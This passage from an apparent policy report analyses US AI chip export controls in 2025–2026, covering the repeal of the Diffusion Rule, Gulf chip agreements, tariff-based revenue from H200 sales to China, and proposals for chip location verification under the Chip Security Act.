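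Everyone knew about the change, so it was not creep in Koops's sense. But it bypassed the process that would have made officials explain which parts of the rule protected weights, which steered investment, and whether they meant to drop both. The rule's main security standards, due to apply from January 15, 2026, never bound anyone. When the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, officials were under orders to ignore the only export control written specifically for model weights.

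Some older controls still applied. BIS required licenses for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). Since 2023 it had also required licenses for shipments to other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The end of the Diffusion Rule removed the published caps for those two countries but not the license requirement, so their governments had to negotiate.

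### The Gulf agreements

President Trump was visiting the Gulf the week of the announcement. In Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president presented plans for an AI campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build the campus, and American companies would operate data centers there. Press reports described a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

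In return, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and keep the technology from being diverted to unapproved users. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Saudi Arabia, which Trump had visited first, announced a wider commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States, and the Saudi company DataVolt planned to put $20 billion into American AI data centers and energy infrastructure.

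The actual licenses came later and were smaller. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved the first Nvidia sales under the UAE agreement, for projects that did not include G42, after the UAE made firm plans to invest in the United States. In November the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These chips are at least twice as powerful as the GPUs the White House used as its unit of count in January, so each approval probably exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for an entire country. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

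The security terms of the bargain addressed a real worry. G42 had earlier worked with the Chinese company Huawei, and members of Congress feared that chips in the Gulf would end up serving Chinese customers. An official could reasonably make a sale conditional on the removal of Chinese equipment and on regular reports.

The investment half of the UAE agreement uses the government's power to grant chip licenses to attract investment. A data center in Texas does nothing to secure one in Abu Dhabi, and if the first licenses waited until the investment plans were ready, as Bloomberg's account suggests, those plans affected the timing of the licenses. The Biden rule had already pursued the same aim by requiring American companies to match each chip abroad with at least one at home. The UAE agreement asked a foreign government to do something similar at its own expense. Supporters can also cite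 ECRA's language on technological leadership.

The two approaches differed mainly in how outsiders could judge the decision. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company in Poland or Saudi Arabia could read what security it needed and how many chips it could expect. Under the Gulf agreements, officials privately set terms for each buyer that combined security promises with investment. Another government could not tell whether it needed to improve its data centers or offer more money to get chips. Washington would soon seek money directly, as a share of chipmakers' revenue from sales to China.

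### The draft of early 2026

BIS then tried to write a general rule. On February 26, 2026, it sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office for review. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the federal regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, quotes the official description, under which the rule would provide "a more streamlined framework". According to press accounts, however, the draft would have required a license for AI chips sent almost anywhere, including to the allies that Biden's rule had exempted.

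The conditions grew with the size of the purchase. For the largest, of about 200,000 chips, the buyer's side would have had to invest in American data centers or provide security guarantees. Reports differ on the lower thresholds and on what buyers would have had to do at each.

Security guarantees reduce the risk that a very large cluster will train a dangerous model for the wrong people, or that someone will steal the weights it holds. Investment in Ohio or Texas reduces neither risk. If the "or" let a buyer meet the condition with investment alone, officials would have been accepting money in place of protection for the shipments where protection mattered most. Under the Gulf agreements, by contrast, buyers had promised both guarantees and investment.

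The draft would have improved on private bargaining in one way, by putting the terms in writing. Governments could have compared them, and a court or Congress could have asked what investment had to do with national security. The draft would also have made the same bargain possible with every ally.

The budget office's website showed on March 13 that the department had withdrawn the draft, but gave no reason. An administration official told reporters that discussions of the proposal had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

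### The rule that replaced it

The Diffusion Rule's replacement appeared in November 2026 with a different main target, Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers abroad instead of importing chips. Miller & Chevalier point out that the Diffusion Rule had also tried to restrict such rentals. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That is only about 760 GPUs by the White House's 2025 count.

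In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The announcement does not explain the arrangement. ECRA directs the president to exercise the powers it grants primarily through the Commerce Department, so BIS's description raises the question of who decided the rule's purpose.

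According to Morrison Foerster's law firm analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19 and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule. It ended the national caps and the control on model weights. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that it also ended the advance approvals for data centers and the security standards attached to them. The United States therefore no longer has an export control written specifically for the weights of advanced models. Of the Diffusion Rule's two aims, controlling those weights had the clearer link to AI safety.

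The other aim remains in a new form. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion to China, but it exempts sales to companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports them. If a Malaysian company and an American one each want 10,000 GPUs for neighboring sites in Johor, only the Malaysian company's supplier needs a license.

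The exclusion for American companies can also be defended on security grounds, because they answer directly to American courts and BIS can punish them more easily than a Malaysian company that resells chips. But it depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a careful Malaysian operator can't get it even though careless American ones can. Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter and was recommending Nvidia's shares, welcomed the rule because it favors American companies over foreign competitors. His reading is not evidence of what officials intended, but the Malaysian and Brazilian governments can read the rule the same way.

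BIS also pressured data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold, giving them 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of these existing services contestable. An operator that believes it has broken no law may still comply, because it will need BIS's permission for its next shipment of chips. BIS is using future licenses to control present services, but it is doing so for the same purpose as the rule itself, so the issue is more the extent of the agency's authority than mission creep. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

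## Chip sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue

The November 2026 rule restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent American AI chips abroad. But for more than a year before that, the Trump administration had been letting Nvidia and AMD sell some chips directly to Chinese buyers, on the understanding that the US government would get a percentage of the revenue.

### From 15 percent to 25 percent

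Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, keeping its processing power low enough to stay within limits that BIS had tightened in 2023. In April 2025 the US government stopped H20 exports anyway by requiring a license. Three months later it quietly assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down.

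The haggling over the government's share makes this a clear case of reuse of permission, because whether the share is 15 or 20 percent doesn't affect what a Chinese buyer might do with a chip. The deal raised little money. Nvidia told investors that the government had published no rule for collecting its share, and Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly over suspicions that Nvidia's chips contained tracking features.

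On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X in China for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by BIS's measure of processing performance. The administration had blocked H20 sales eight months earlier, then allowed them for a lower fee.

### Why the government could not simply charge for a license

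ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering an application for an export license. Trump had described the percentage as his price for approving the sales, which makes it hard to argue that a share of later sales is not a fee for considering the application.

The Constitution is a bigger obstacle, because it bars any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a port charge on exported cargo because it rose with the value of the cargo rather than with the exporter's use of the port. A percentage of chip revenue has the same flaw, since it also rises with the value of the goods.

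Defenders could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, although a company that cannot sell without a license can hardly refuse. They could also argue that a chip shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to China is not exported from any American state, so the ban on export taxes might not cover it. No court ruled on either argument before the administration found a different method.

### Section 232 and the detour through the United States

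Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The commerce secretary must first investigate and report within 270 days. If the secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether to agree and how to respond. The section sets no maximum tariff or expiry date, and it requires officials to consider how closely the country's economic welfare is related to its security. President Ford used it to impose oil import fees in the 1970s, and Trump used it to impose tariffs on steel and aluminum in 2018. The Supreme Court's ruling against the IEEPA tariffs did not affect Section 232.

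On January 14, 2026, Trump signed a proclamation under this section, which appears in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It put a 25 percent tariff on "a very narrow category" of advanced chips. The next day a new BIS rule took effect that ended the presumption that officials would deny licenses to sell such chips to China. Officials would now decide case by case. The two measures work together as follows:

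1. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes H200 chips for Nvidia. Nvidia cannot easily ship them straight to China, because BIS still presumes denial for exports from abroad.
2. Nvidia therefore brings the chips into the United States and pays the 25 percent tariff. The proclamation exempts chips for several American uses, including data centers, research and startups, but not chips that will leave again after testing.
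3. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment.
4. Nvidia exports the chips to China under its license. Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out such refunds.

If Nvidia declares a value of $30 million for a shipment, the government collects $7.5 million. That is a quarter of the sale price only if the declared value is what the Chinese customer pays.

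Because the chips must be tested in the United States, the tariff can apply to them. The BIS rule requires testing in the "customs territory of the United States", which excludes foreign trade zones, where companies can handle goods without paying duty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the combination of the testing requirement and the tariff as a "mechanism to collect a 25 percent premium on each covered sale".

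The tariff does not fit the threat that the proclamation describes. According to the commerce secretary's findings, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully makes only about 10 percent of those it needs, so a break in foreign supply could disable anything from missiles to pacemakers. Sending an H200 chip through an American laboratory for a few days on its way to China does not increase that dependence. The body of the proclamation does not mention China. Officials followed the procedure in Section 232, and the courts have read the section broadly, so the tariff may well be lawful. But the government is still reusing its authority for another purpose, because it is applying a law against harmful imports to collect money on exports.

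The detour also creates a new constitutional problem, because chips that pass through a laboratory in California do leave an American state. Since the 1880s the Supreme Court has read the ban on export taxes to cover duties imposed on goods because they are intended for export. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as falling on chips "not intended for use in the United States", which comes close to that definition.

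The government can answer that the tariff also applies to some chips that stay in the country. The data center exemption covers only facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI, so an established company with a smaller facility might owe the duty. A court could settle the question if an importer sued, but Nvidia and AMD pay the tariff to make sales they want, which gives them a reason not to sue.

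### How the tariff picks out two chips

The tariff covers chips that fall within two narrow bands of performance. One measure is total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The Diffusion Rule also used this measure. The other is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. The table compares the manufacturers' published specifications with the bands that Wilson Sonsini lists.

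| | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 8-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 2,615 |
| Total processing performance (speed × 8) | 15,832 | 20,920 |
| Tariff band for processing performance | 14,000–17,500 | 20,800–21,100 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| Tariff band for memory bandwidth | 4,500–5,000 | 5,800–6,200 |

The tariff does not cover closely related chips. Nvidia's older H100 has the same processing performance as the H200 but a lower memory bandwidth, about 3,350 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI300X matches the MI325X in processing performance but has a bandwidth of only 5,300 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200, which American data centers want more than any of these, is too powerful for either band. There would be no reason to exclude all three from a tariff meant to reduce American dependence on foreign chips.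 The bands make sense only as a description of the two chips Trump had offered China in December.

The export rule sets ceilings instead of bands. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is under the processing performance ceiling by less than half a percent.

### What an exporter must show

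The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives national security as its purpose, but its conditions serve three different aims:

- Security: The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons programs, and such users must not get remote access to them. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its customers. The laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.
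- Supply for US buyers: The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Exports must not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. Sales to China must stay within half of the computing power that the exporter has sold in the United States.
- Revenue: The testing must take place in US customs territory. The rule does not mention the tariff, and the test has a real security function, but a trustworthy laboratory in Taiwan could perform the same one.

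The customer checks matter most if the buyer is a cloud company. Suppose a Chinese cloud provider buys 20,000 H200s and rents them to a carmaker and a university. Before BIS considers the application, Nvidia must obtain the names of these remote users, and of any others located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. It must also verify that nobody will, without BIS's agreement, pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the application. If the university later wants to give its model to a defense institute, the provider is supposed to prevent it.

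These are sensible questions, and similar ones appeared in the Diffusion Rule. But Nvidia would have to rely largely on what the Chinese provider told it. BIS promises to check relevant parts of the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but doesn't explain how it would find out who is using a server in Guizhou. The supply conditions are easier to enforce because the evidence is in Nvidia's sales records in the United States.

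BIS also kept a way to stop exports quickly. It may disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", including by private letter. Any exporter using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. Officials could use this power against a dishonest laboratory, or to slow sales during a trade dispute without announcing a change of policy.

### What the 50 percent limit allows

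BIS measures the limit in processing performance and applies it to each product separately, counting from the day the chip first shipped to American customers. Suppose Nvidia has sold one million H200s for use in the United States:

- Computing power sold in the United States: 1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 billion units
- Limit for China and Macau: half of that, or 7.9 billion units
- Number of H200s: 7.9 billion ÷ 15,832 = 500,000

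Because the calculation compares sales of the same chip, the limit is one chip for China for every two sold in the US. It applies to the running total, so China's share in any one year can be much higher. If American customers switch from H200s to newer models, Nvidia can still send all 500,000 to China the following year, when China might be the only large buyer.

BIS justifies the conditions as a group on security grounds, saying they are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A two-to-one ratio supports that aim, but only for one type of chip. It does not limit how much computing power China gets, because the allowance grows whenever American companies buy more. Half a million H200s is ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year cap for a country such as Poland, and that rule treated China as a threat.

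### The GAIN AI Act

Members of Congress had already tried to put American buyers first. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) summarizes the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American businesses before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included a version in its annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final text in December 2025.

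The bill would have added an industrial aim to a security control. If no one in the United States wanted the chips, the bill's priority rule would have been satisfied, but any danger from the Chinese military using them would be the same. Its supporters could answer that computing power is itself a strategic resource, so every chip that goes to an American company instead of a Chinese one widens the American lead. That argument is reasonable when chips are scarce, but it weakens as supply grows.

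Clear commercial interests were also at stake. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy many AI chips, reportedly supported the bill, while Nvidia opposed it, saying the shortage it was meant to solve did not exist. The January rule then adopted much of the idea without a vote in Congress by requiring exporters to certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders. Congress had exempted export control rules from the usual public comment requirement, so chip buyers and sellers had no formal chance to comment on the rule beforehand.

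### The administration's case

Officials argued, as Huang had for years, that selling the H200 would keep China dependent on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch to Huawei's, and Huawei would lose sales it needs to fund better chips. In April 2026 Huang told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

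Trump put more weight on money. In a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, he said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and "benefit American taxpayers". The benefit to taxpayers has been small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, which was about 2 percent of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. A 25 percent share of those sales is $600 million.

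Chip licenses also gave Washington something to trade. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales in July 2025 to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Trump's decision on the H200 followed a summit with President Xi Jinping. Trading licenses this way fits ECRA better than the rest of the case does, because foreign policy is one of the statute's purposes and a supply of magnets is a security interest. That reasoning supports exchanging a license for magnets but not for a percentage of sales.

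### What the price implies about the risk

Critics in both parties thought the chips were too dangerous to sell on these terms. At a congressional hearing on the day of the proclamation, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that private Chinese companies buy chips for uses that end up helping the military. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress to "reverse the policy". Mast had already introduced a bill that would let Congress review such licenses.

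A separate objection to the 25 percent tariff applies even if the H200 is fairly harmless. The tariff makes the chip more expensive but no less useful to an army. Because the payment doesn't reduce the risk, it could not justify a sale that officials thought was too dangerous, and they could have approved an acceptable one without it. Charging for approval therefore suggests that officials had always been willing to negotiate over the risk.

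ECRA lists the objectives that export controls may serve, and raising revenue is not among them. That makes it harder for an official to defend approving a sale in a close case by pointing to the money, even though governments often accept small risks for economic gains. The tariff also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

Allies also have reason to care about the revenue share. Washington has spent years asking the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling advanced chipmaking machines to China, which has cost those companies a lot of money. A Dutch minister may now ask why a Dutch company should give up sales because of a danger that the United States tolerates in exchange for payment. European governments made a similar complaint about American grain sales during the pipeline embargo.

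The choice of buyers strengthened the critics' case. On November 19, 2026, Mast used a power under ECRA to publish normally confidential licensing records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the Commerce Department approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

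All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list itself does not prohibit exports, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licenses. Even so, BIS was approving large sales to companies that the Pentagon regarded, or would soon regard, as tied to the Chinese military. The records also show that officials approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, so they did not approve everything for the sake of the tariff.

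### Beijing's restrictions and Nvidia's halt

China was reluctant to buy the chips. In January 2026, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to Mayer Brown. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports were still "trivial", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

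Beijing let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent in August, using its own case-by-case import licenses. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia cannot have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales in the latest quarter, because $2.4 billion divided among 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200.

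On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

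Beijing's restrictions partly support the administration's theory. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks China would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. Chinese officials limited the sales, apparently because they agree with Huang that large sales would prolong China's dependence. But the policy could not create much dependence without their cooperation. The critics' worst fear has not come true either, since far fewer chips have reached the mainland than BIS approved.

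Chinese developers still use American hardware. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's more powerful Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. An export lawyer suggested that the training may have happened in data centers outside China, the route that the November rule restricts.

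## Tracking AI chips, and the precedent of UN inspectors in Iraq

Chinese developers can get American chips that BIS has not licensed for China by renting them in a data center abroad or buying them from smugglers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* lists plenty of evidence of smuggling, although Jensen Huang maintained in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold Nvidia's H100, and the Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, told Transformer that usually a shell company legally imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears. In December 2026 Huang acknowledged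 to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

BIS has too few people to look for the chips itself. Many members of Congress therefore want location verification, any method of checking where an exported AI chip is. This could also help with safety, since rival governments that agreed to limit dangerous training runs would need some way to count each other's chips. But information about who has how many chips, and where, is useful for many other purposes.

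### How a signal's delay locates a chip

The best-known method measures delay. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key built into it, so the server knows which chip answered. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal took at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment takes time to respond.

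Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has bought chips, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 10 ms. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 ms to reply through fiber. The chip is therefore not in Hong Kong, though it could be in Malaysia, Singapore or part of Indonesia. Replies to servers in other cities would narrow the area further.

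In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) points out that an attacker can add signal delay but not remove it. Tampering therefore enlarges the area where the chip could be, which looks suspicious, as long as the verifier assumes the right signal speed. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per ms, so a verifier worried about a private radio link would have to allow for 1,500 km instead of 1,000.

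The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 ms to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location. One way would be to extract the chip's key and have another machine answer from the permitted place.

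Delay measurements do not show what a chip is computing or who is using it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes mandatory tracking, gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that might belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model.

A government learns much more when it combines the locations of many chips with their owners' names. If a record showed 20,000 chips at a French developer's site in January and 60,000 in June, an official would know that the developer had tripled its computing power, perhaps before its investors did.

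Location verification would be fairly cheap. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Research by Grunewald's colleagues suggests that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a companion bill in the House. The original text (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) presented tracking partly as a way to loosen export controls, because better detection of smuggling could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026.

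That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, and would let the department choose the type. In June the bill's House sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a later text for the annual defense bill, with these options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that the commerce secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
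- location checks through a landmark server
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a prohibited country

Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the "periodic" inspections in the first option need not be random, so an operator who knew the date could move chips out before the auditors arrived.

Supporters say the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, makes this claim in *The Chip Security Act*, its defense of an earlier text. But the June text only says that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the secretary to require a kill switch. That wording would not stop the secretary from requiring one anyway, and another clause preserves the department's other powers under ECRA. After further study, the secretary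 could also require "enhanced" mechanisms, and the methods to be studied include ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of a chip. If Congress wants a ban, it can write that the secretary may not require a kill switch.

The June text would let the department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip, and make sellers and distributors supply the information, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that location data "stays with companies unless there's a problem to report". The text applies ECRA's confidentiality rule, which restricts publication but does not limit officials to using the record against smuggling. The department could also set different requirements for different countries and companies in light of "foreign policy objectives", which could mean stricter checks where smuggling is common, but also lighter checks for a government that had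 made a trade concession.

In July 2026 senators added the act and two other chip bills to a package of amendments to their version of the defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include all three in the final bill. The leaders had not released the final text by December 4, so it was unclear whether it still included the record of users or the wording on kill switches.

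### The industry's objections and the Clipper chip

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia is a member, but its staff privately told Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and lets customers prove their location to BIS auditors. It determines location partly by signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

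That announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for Nvidia's newer chips. The industry's commercial objection is stronger. Foreign buyers may not want chips that report to an American regulator, and some could turn to Huawei. According to Transformer, Huawei's chips are still far behind in quality and quantity, so few buyers could switch soon without getting worse chips or fewer of them. Supporters of tracking reply that without it, Washington might restrict sales to whole regions, which would push buyers away faster.

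Security specialists worry about what else the mechanism could do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compares it to the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device with a spare key for investigators. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users shut the government out while still encrypting their messages. Very few companies used the chip, and political support for it collapsed. The episode is better evidence that people can evade a mandatory mechanism than that hackers will exploit one, though the Center says, incorrectly, that the flaw let outsiders use the government's means of access.

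The comparison fails in other ways too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that a location check needs no new hardware and cannot read the data on a chip, whereas reading data was the whole purpose of Clipper. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw cause for concern in the 2025 Senate version of the bill, which told two departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips. That could include switching them off. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, had already proposed chips that do a limited amount of work before their owner must renew a license.

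Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect to others. If Congress passed it openly, the bill would not be mission creep, but it would build on the same ability to identify each chip. An official who could refuse a license would have power over chips a customer already owned, whereas an export license only matters before the sale.

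### China's summons of Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The US government had let Nvidia resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features, and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It presented no evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

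Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Later that August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate from Nvidia's chips, but they made the Chinese accusation seem more plausible.

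Beijing had other reasons to discourage H20 purchases. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and pressure on Nvidia was useful in trade talks. The Financial Times reported that officials also took offense when Commerce Secretary Lutnick said Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much each motive mattered. Security officials anywhere would be cautious about foreign chips in sensitive networks, and the Chip Security Act made Beijing's accusation plausible long before the act could put a tracker in any chip. But the timing and the lack of evidence suggest that the summons was at least partly commercial or political.

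### From tracking chips to identifying their users

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia does not need to smuggle anything, so knowing where the chips are does not help catch it. Officials have therefore also tried to find out who uses American computing power.

American officials first proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers as a measure against cyberattacks. Foreign hackers often rent American servers to attack American targets, then abandon them before investigators can trace them. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order relied on the national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended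 the plan to AI by telling the department to require providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

BIS combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. Providers would have to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have to report the large training runs. BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office a year later.

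The plan had moved from catching hackers to monitoring AI developers, but this was not mission creep, because the government made the change through a published order and a proposal open to public comment. Still, the emergency behind the plan concerned cyberattacks, so the government had to describe large AI models as a hacking risk to bring them under the rule. The plan would also have affected Americans, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign until it has checked everyone.

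The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS use export law to control foreigners' remote access to controlled items. BIS's existing powers under ECRA clearly cover shipping a chip or releasing controlled technology, but it is much less clear that they cover renting out time on a chip that stays where it is. The measures Scott approved in December also include language on remote access.

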